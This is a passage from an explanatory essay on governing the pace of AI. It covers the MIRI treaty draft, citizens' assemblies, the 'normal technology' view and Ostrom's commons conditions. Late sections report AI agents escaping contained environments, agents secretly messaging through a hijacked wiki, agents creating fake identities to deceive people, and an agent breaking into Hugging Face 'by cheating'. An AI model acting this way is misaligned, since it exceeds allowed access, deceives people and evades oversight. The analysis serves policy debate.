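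Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the system, but think the present race is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is strong if the race would end with one winner in control of its AI, but weaker if several developers would stay roughly level, because a treaty could then concentrate power that would otherwise stay divided.

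The danger also depends on what the institution can do. An inspection agency can refuse permission, but it has no advanced AI of its own to use against anyone. A joint project would have the world's best model and the right to prevent others from building one. Whoever took control of the project would gain much more than someone who took control of an inspection agency, so the project would need stronger safeguards.

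Surveillance is a particular worry with Plan A, because so much of the economy would run on monitored computers. The *AI 2040* critique reports that the plan would guarantee at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide on which companies kept no record of people's conversations with AI. It would allow up to 100 billion without that protection, a million times as many. A Plan A co-author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing were private, and that surveillance would be even worse under most of the alternatives. So negotiators could add stronger privacy protection, but a commenter doubted that they would, because the governments negotiating the plan would gain from leaving it out.

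Either design would need an outside reviewer to judge its decisions. The MIRI draft provides for a conference of all members every three years to review the agreement, but only the Council could change anything. The agency would be more accountable if it answered to an independent court, published its reasons, and lost its powers unless members renewed them. In an emergency, some of these safeguards would have to wait until afterwards, and inspectors could not publish everything they knew without helping others cheat.

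Smaller countries have a related complaint: the MIRI draft would subject them to rules written by two governments. Scher and colleagues say that the arrangement reflects where power lies and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. No agreement can work without the United States and China, but they don't need all the votes. The Council could include a few members elected by the other countries, or require those countries' consent for permanent changes. Either change would slow decisions, and the United States or China might refuse to join.

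Another objection is that treaty bodies can take years to agree. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by starting with a ban. Nobody could legally exceed the limit while members argued, so delay would usually favour caution. The agency would have to act quickly only if someone found a way around the limit, and the draft provides a 30-day emergency power for that case. The United States and China would still have to agree to renew any emergency change.

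Caution also has drawbacks. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out general models that might help cure diseases or prevent accidents. Scher and colleagues would reduce this loss by letting people use existing models and making exceptions for specialised ones, such as those for drug discovery. Kokotajlo argues that even AI frozen at its present level would transform the economy over 20 years. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a long delay also prolongs dangers that better AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

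About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose better AI could have prevented all of those deaths. By a rough calculation that counts only people alive today, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. With a more realistic figure for the deaths AI could prevent, a much smaller reduction would be enough. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all if researchers made no useful progress during it, or if it ended in a faster race.

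## A proposal for a citizens' assembly

Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide for everyone how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for earlier cures, which is partly a question of values. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 23, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose giving that decision to ordinary people through a citizens' assembly. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of frontier developers and national governments.

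The proposal describes the race between companies as part of the race between countries, because American developers and officials cite China when they argue against binding rules. It treats both races as stag hunts, or assurance problems, so slowing them would require inspection and "a witness that is credible to all parties", but not a world regulator. Embedded evaluators can inspect a developer, but its rivals have little reason to trust them, because the developer has engaged them and they judge it by its own risk thresholds.

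An assembly could help by setting the thresholds itself, while evaluators reported the facts. With the payoffs in the first table, however, even trusted evaluators would not stop companies from racing.

### How it would work

A month earlier, Landemore had described a process for reaching a global assembly in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She writes that if there were a few years to spare, she would begin with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible. Because there may not be time, she instead proposes three stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

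| Stage | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation by chatbot | Potentially hundreds of millions of users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI | Within months, a short draft on what AI should do and never do |
| Online deliberation | People who talk to one another, with AI moderating | A fuller text that corrects the draft |
| Assemblies | Members of local and national assemblies, then of a global one | A final text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

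Landemore wants technology companies to contribute money, and governments to provide public funding, official standing and a commitment to act on the results. The United Nations would convene the global assembly and make sure that companies did not end up owning a process they had begun.

The first stage fits badly with the independence that Landemore and Tang later called for, since the developers would run the chatbots that asked the questions and summarised the answers. Landemore acknowledges that these models are not neutral. She cites an investigation in which *The Economist* compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found some more secular or individualist than any society. She also concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. In her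 plan, the human stages would correct any exclusions in the first.

The August plan is also mainly about what AI is for, not how fast it should advance. For example, a rule that AI must never help to make a biological weapon does not restrict the size of the next training run. To set the pace, an assembly would also have to choose a limit, such as the level of risk at which training must stop.

### Choosing people by lot

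Selection by lot, or *sortition*, is best known from juries. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually hold two lotteries. They invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. In Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, Landemore explains that members are paid and that experts and facilitators support them. She cites the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which has counted close to 800 bodies chosen by lot to advise governments.

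Defenders of sortition think it provides legitimacy that the other candidates lack. DemNext's *AI governance* argues that neither company owners and workers, nor experts, nor politicians can resolve such political dilemmas alone. Experts may know best how likely a disaster is, but that gives them no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept. Company heads profit from developing AI quickly. Elected governments have a mandate, but only from their own voters, and people in Nigeria or Brazil would share the risk of an American decision. Claudia Chwalisz, DemNext's founder, adds in Denizen's *Citizens assemblies* that members chosen by lot don't have to finance a campaign or seek re-election, which removes much of a lobbyist's influence.

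A fairly small group can reflect a large population. If half of humanity wanted slower AI development, then 19 times out of 20, between 40 and 60 percent of a random assembly of 100 people would want it too. With 1,000 members, the range would be 47 to 53 percent. Real assemblies are less representative because most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may care more about the subject. Organisers can correct for differences in age or education, but they can hardly correct for differences in how much people care.

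A global lottery would also distribute seats very differently from power in the AI race. Out of 100 members, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That treats individuals equally, but it gives the US government little reason to accept the result. Members from countries that punish dissent might be afraid to disagree with their governments.

### What earlier assemblies achieved

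| Assembly | Members | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–2018 | 99 and a chair | 18 months, including five weekends on abortion | A referendum ended the constitutional ban on abortion |
| France, on climate, 2019–2020 | 150 | Seven weekends over nearly nine months | 149 proposals, of which the government adopted about a tenth unchanged |
| Global Assembly, on climate, 2021 | 100 | About 11 weeks online | A declaration that no government had to answer |
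| Taiwan, on AI scam adverts, 2024 | 447 | One day online | A law that makes large platforms verify advertisers |

Ireland is the strongest example in support of Landemore's proposal. Its politicians had avoided changing the abortion ban for decades. In the citizens' assembly, 64 percent of voting members supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the recommendations and the government called a referendum, in which 66.4 percent of voters approved repeal. Parliament legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks, but left out some grounds for later abortions that the assembly had supported. The assembly's work on referendums and parliamentary terms had little effect.

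In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. He immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and his government weakened many others. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. According to the environmental news site Reporterre, about a tenth of the proposals were adopted in full. Ministers, who also counted partial adoption, gave much higher figures. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

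A later French convention, on the end of life, recommended allowing assisted dying under certain conditions. Landemore, who helped to govern it, told Democracy Technologies that after a bill reached Parliament, Macron called the members back for another weekend to account to them for what had happened since the convention. An assembly on AI could also meet again to question the developers and officials who had received its recommendations.

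Taiwan's assembly dealt directly with AI, because fraudsters were using deepfakes, realistic fake videos and images, to advertise scams. According to Tang, then the digital minister, the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people who matched the wider population. They met at online tables of ten. Tang says that AI software summarised the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions, and that a proposal could leave a table only if everyone there could live with it. That rule kept out the most drastic ideas and helped to produce a workable advertising law, but it could also block a proposal to halt AI development, even if most members wanted one.

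Developers have run their own experiments in consulting the public. Landemore reports that in 2023 Anthropic and a partner collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and that in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. Meta held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. But Anthropic remained free not to ask for the public's advice, and the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, came from a small internal team that had consulted a few outside experts and the model itself.

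### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that Americans would welcome slower AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Wording explains some of the range. The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University, which asked about slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated". The lowest came from a CBS News and YouGov poll that did not include that condition. Among its respondents, 68 percent of Democrats but only 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

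None of the five asked who should set the pace. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey came closer, finding that 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Distrust of both leaves room for another kind of decision-maker, but it does not show that the public would trust an assembly of a hundred people chosen by lot.

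### Expertise, agendas and time

Xiyue (2026) admires citizens' assemblies but argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that they should not diagnose technical failures, because members usually lack the specialised knowledge and the details they would need might be dangerous to share. Xiyue thinks assemblies could develop sound norms about safety and responsibility. An assembly could therefore decide how much danger is acceptable and leave evaluators to judge whether a model exceeds that level.

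That division of labour is harder to keep when the experts disagree. If one witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 20, the members have to decide whom to believe before they can apply their values. Juries face the same problem with expert witnesses. More preparation would help. *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a rival design in which 100 representative Americans would receive a three-month briefing before a two-year term. They would choose among AI model constitutions written by others. However, experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, so people with a stake in the outcome would shape what the members learned.

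Whoever picks the questions and speakers for a citizens' assembly has much influence over its answers. Ireland's parliament chose its assembly's topics. Campaigners have already started to plan how to influence an assembly on AI. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* encourages scientists who worry about AI safety to appear on television or popular YouTube channels, so that members will think of asking for them. Companies could do the same with more money. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) propose that the UN commission the process but leave its design to separate groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy. They would also put former assembly members on the governing body, balanced between rich and poor regions. This would make it harder for one interest to control the agenda, though AI leaders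 would still help to design a process meant to restrain them.

Assemblies are also slow. More than two years passed between the opening of Ireland's assembly and the start of legal abortion services. Landemore proposes starting with the chatbot consultation, so that some public statement exists even if time runs out. But this stage, the fastest, is also the least representative and the most dependent on developers. If time did run out, the world would be left with the statement that has the weakest claim to represent it.

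A citizens' assembly could not deliberate while rogue agents were breaking into computers. Xiyue notes the conflict between responding swiftly and the democratic principle that authority should stay within limits the public has set. The assembly could reduce this conflict by deciding in advance who may order an emergency halt, on what evidence and for how long.

### What would make anyone obey

Landemore does not claim the result would be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against violators. Countries that refused to take part might lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. She concedes that states violate the declaration every day, but thinks a shared norm would be better than none.

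The comparison also shows how long this can take. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned it into binding law took effect in 1976. Exclusion from chip supplies could work much sooner, but the United States and a few companies control most of the supply. They, not the assembly, would have to impose the penalty, perhaps on themselves.

Where an assembly has changed the law, somebody with power was willing to act on its advice. Ireland's government could call a referendum, and Taiwan's legislature could regulate the platforms. The assemblies made those decisions easier to defend. An assembly on AI could do the same for a president or chief executive who already wanted to slow down but feared looking weak, and it would make it harder for others to say that nobody knew what the public wanted. France's experience suggests what happens to an assembly's proposals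 when the government loses interest. Hélène Landemore told PKU Financial Review that a lack of political will worried her more than AI itself (*Hélène Landemore*, 2026).

A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, and has sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. The Dialogue would give an assembly an official audience, but it cannot impose rules either.

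If the assembly had real power, it would be hard to hold accountable. Its members would not have to seek re-election, which protects them from lobbyists but also means that nobody could vote them out for a bad decision. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that telling people to accept an assembly's conclusions means asking them to defer blindly to members they did not choose. In Ireland, voters made the final decision in referendums. A global assembly could put its proposals to national referendums where governments allowed them, as Landemore suggests, but China's government would be unlikely to hold one, and the United States has no procedure for a national referendum.

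## The view that no single decision-maker is needed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with the assumption behind treaties, speed limits and citizens' assemblies that somebody ought to set the pace of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that society can manage AI much as it managed electricity and the internet, which changed the world without anyone being in charge of them.

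### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often lump together as AI progress. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products, and *diffusion* is the spread of those products through society. Frontier developers compete mainly on invention. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm once people use it, so the later stages matter more. They expect those stages to take decades.

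The main precedent for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, factories gained little from it, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. AI seems to face similar delays. One study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool that the software company Epic built to detect sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs it was trained on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

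Developers also need to see products fail in the real world before they can fix them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this is slow: failures take time to happen, and people may not want to be test subjects.

These delays would give ordinary institutions time to act. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all cut corners on safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the costs. Self-driving cars are a newer case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber's fatal crash to show how competition can make a company careless. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Uber afterwards had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Several regulators shared the work. Each could act only within its own territory and answered to the courts and voters there, and none set a speed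 for the whole industry.

This worked partly because a crash is easy to trace to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the harms of social media are much harder to trace, and that regulators have been slow to deal with them. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Resilience instead of central control

Their policy is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They would rely on email filters and browser warnings to stop fraud, because when a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether a marketer or a thief will send it. They also favour competition, open models and *polycentric* regulation, in which several regulators share the work.

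They oppose *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. As training gets cheaper, governments would need more and more surveillance to enforce such rules, which is also a problem for the MIRI draft treaty. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a single flaw could expose them all. And if thieves stole a model's weights, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

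The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They conceded that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new model immediately. But they argued that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay attackers by a few months at most.

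They call a measure extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic the following month arguably did all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and even a few months could matter to a hospital that needed to repair its software. Jackson (2026) also supports resilience and, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, wants it at the core of national AI strategy. The proposal is weakest on who would carry it out. Legislators would have to fund the defences and many agencies would have to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government does badly.

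### What they have said since the summer

Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* on July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement made the future unlike the past. In September, he warned against reading Anthropic's figures on automated research as a sign that such a change was close. Many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code, he said, but they still needed engineers, and it was unclear whether users were getting better software. He expects people to keep the work that is hardest to specify, and thinks this human bottleneck helps them stay in control.

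He also wrote that this control could break down under "full RSI", recursive self-improvement without people in the loop, which he called a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. This is a substantial concession, because such a rule would have to bind every frontier developer, and somebody would have to judge when a company had reached full RSI. Several regulators could share enforcement, but they would first have to agree on the rule.

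*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced in November a research organisation, STABL, that will study self-improvement, among other things. The paper criticises AI executives for ignoring the obstacles between a better model and a changed society, and says some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they concentrate on slowing capabilities. It also says existing institutions need serious reform. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) adds that developers can choose AI's direction as well as its speed, for example by building systems that assist workers instead of replacing them.

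### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gave the best-known evidence that people can manage a shared resource without a single authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had done this without ruining the resource, some for centuries. Many economists had assumed that users of a common pasture or fishery would ruin it unless the state or a private owner took over.

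In one of her cases, also a race, landowners and cities near Los Angeles pumped groundwater as fast as they could because a neighbour could take whatever they left. In 1937, Pasadena sued the other users of its basin. Nearly all of them negotiated a settlement that cut everyone's pumping in proportion, and in 1944 a court imposed it on the one company that refused. A state agency then measured how much each user pumped. No single body had designed this arrangement, but it depended on a court that could bind the holdout.

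Ostrom found eight conditions that successful arrangements tended to share. The AI field meets few of them fully.

| Ostrom's condition | Does the AI field meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear membership and boundaries | Partly |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Partly, through state and European laws |
| Users help to make the rules | Companies do, but most of the people at risk do not |
| Monitoring | Partly, and mostly with the companies' consent |
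| Graduated penalties | Hardly |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No |
| Governments let users organise | Only within the limits of antitrust law |
| Local bodies linked to wider ones | Many bodies, with weak links |

It is fairly clear today who the frontier developers are, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. It will become less clear as training costs fall. No binding arrangement includes both American and Chinese developers.

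Monitoring has improved. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. The company said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Counting a neighbour's cows does not teach a farmer to breed better ones, but evidence about a rival's AI research can help a developer race as well as build trust.

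Penalties are the weakest part of the current system. In Ostrom's communities, a first offender typically paid a small fine, and repeat offenders paid more. For AI developers, there is little between California's trivial fines and the Commerce Department's letter, which took two models offline at once. Regulators do overlap, as Ostrom would have wanted, so if one gives up, another may continue. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the OpenAI incident by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues worry, however, that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents will overlook the managers' decisions and help the company defend itself.

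The comparison with a commons also has limits. AI is not a resource that runs out, though a race may use up the time available for safety work. The communities Ostrom studied could learn from a bad season and change their rules, but a catastrophe might leave no chance to do the same. In 1999, she and several colleagues gave a similar warning about global resources, since there is only one planet to experiment on. Another difficulty is that developers can change an AI system in days, while institutions take months or years to adapt, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out.

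### The case for spreading AI widely

Another argument is that AI is safest when many people have it. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said he liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it" (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). He wanted to distribute AI fairly equally, partly through open-source models. If many groups have similar AI, none can easily dominate the others, and defenders can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Wide distribution would also avoid the concentration of power that makes a global agency or joint project risky.

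But wide distribution also increases the number of possible attackers. Suppose that 1,000 groups have an AI capable of helping with a catastrophic attack, and that each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of attempting one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is 63 percent. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 1 percent, defenders would have to stop about 99 percent of attempts. That may be realistic for phishing, where each failure does limited damage, but it would be hard to achieve against an engineered pandemic.

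It also matters whether frontier development spreads or only the use of AI. In Gan's model, adding frontier developers makes the race more dangerous. Publishing a finished AI model lets more people use AI without directly adding a frontier developer, though it may help others catch up.

### How the predictions compare with 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted their view to be testable, and some of what they expected in 2025 can already be compared with events.

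| What they expected | How it looked by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is less reliable in messy real work than its test scores suggest | Largely right |
| Economic effects take decades | Right so far, but it is early |
| AI's role in AI research grows gradually | Growing fast, with no proven sudden jump |
| Risks arise mainly from deployment | Doubtful |
| Agents trained to pursue a single narrow goal are more ineffective than dangerous | Wrong in at least one serious case |

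The OpenClaw Foundation's new benchmark, ShellBench, gives agents 100 everyday tasks involving untidy emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents using the leading models fail to fully complete four in ten tasks on average. This supports the prediction about reliability, but one set of results cannot show how quickly the gap is closing.

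The economic evidence is weaker. In May, Thompson could still cite ordinary growth and unemployment below 5 percent. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further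 acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

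Kapoor and colleagues think such results hide a growing gap between how well agents do on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The distinction is useful, but easily checked tasks include some very hard problems. OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem is one example, because mathematicians can verify it.

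The incidents are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the normal-technology view. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counted three major cases of agents escaping their contained environments by early September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and OpenAI apparently knew for months without disclosing it. In another, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing created fake human identities to deceive people.

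Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch some quickly. They expected its owners to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. At OpenAI, however, testing continued for weeks after the first warnings, and the damage happened before there was a product for customers to reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the remedies are familiar. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that the agent had done what it was asked, by cheating. Better monitoring and tighter limits on access, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented the break-in. The incident therefore supports their choice of safeguards but weakens their case for regulating the use of AI more than its development.

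### What would prove either side wrong

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are fairly easy to test. They say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did either, people would find it harder to stay in control in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their view would face a greater threat if a developer's AI chose research questions, ran the experiments and built a better successor with hardly any human help, especially if progress then accelerated sharply.

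Their opponents have made bolder forecasts with earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The extrapolation will have been wrong if, at the end of 2027, people still direct the research and progress is no faster even though AI does most of the routine work. The absence of a takeover would be weaker evidence against Christiano's view, because he described a possibility and developers might have avoided it by slowing down.

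Open-weight models offer another test of resilience. If they are only months behind the leading models, people everywhere will soon have hacking abilities that only the leading developers have now. The case for resilience will then depend heavily on whether hospitals and power companies can withstand the attacks that follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change policy if the course of AI changes. That requires someone to notice the change in time, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
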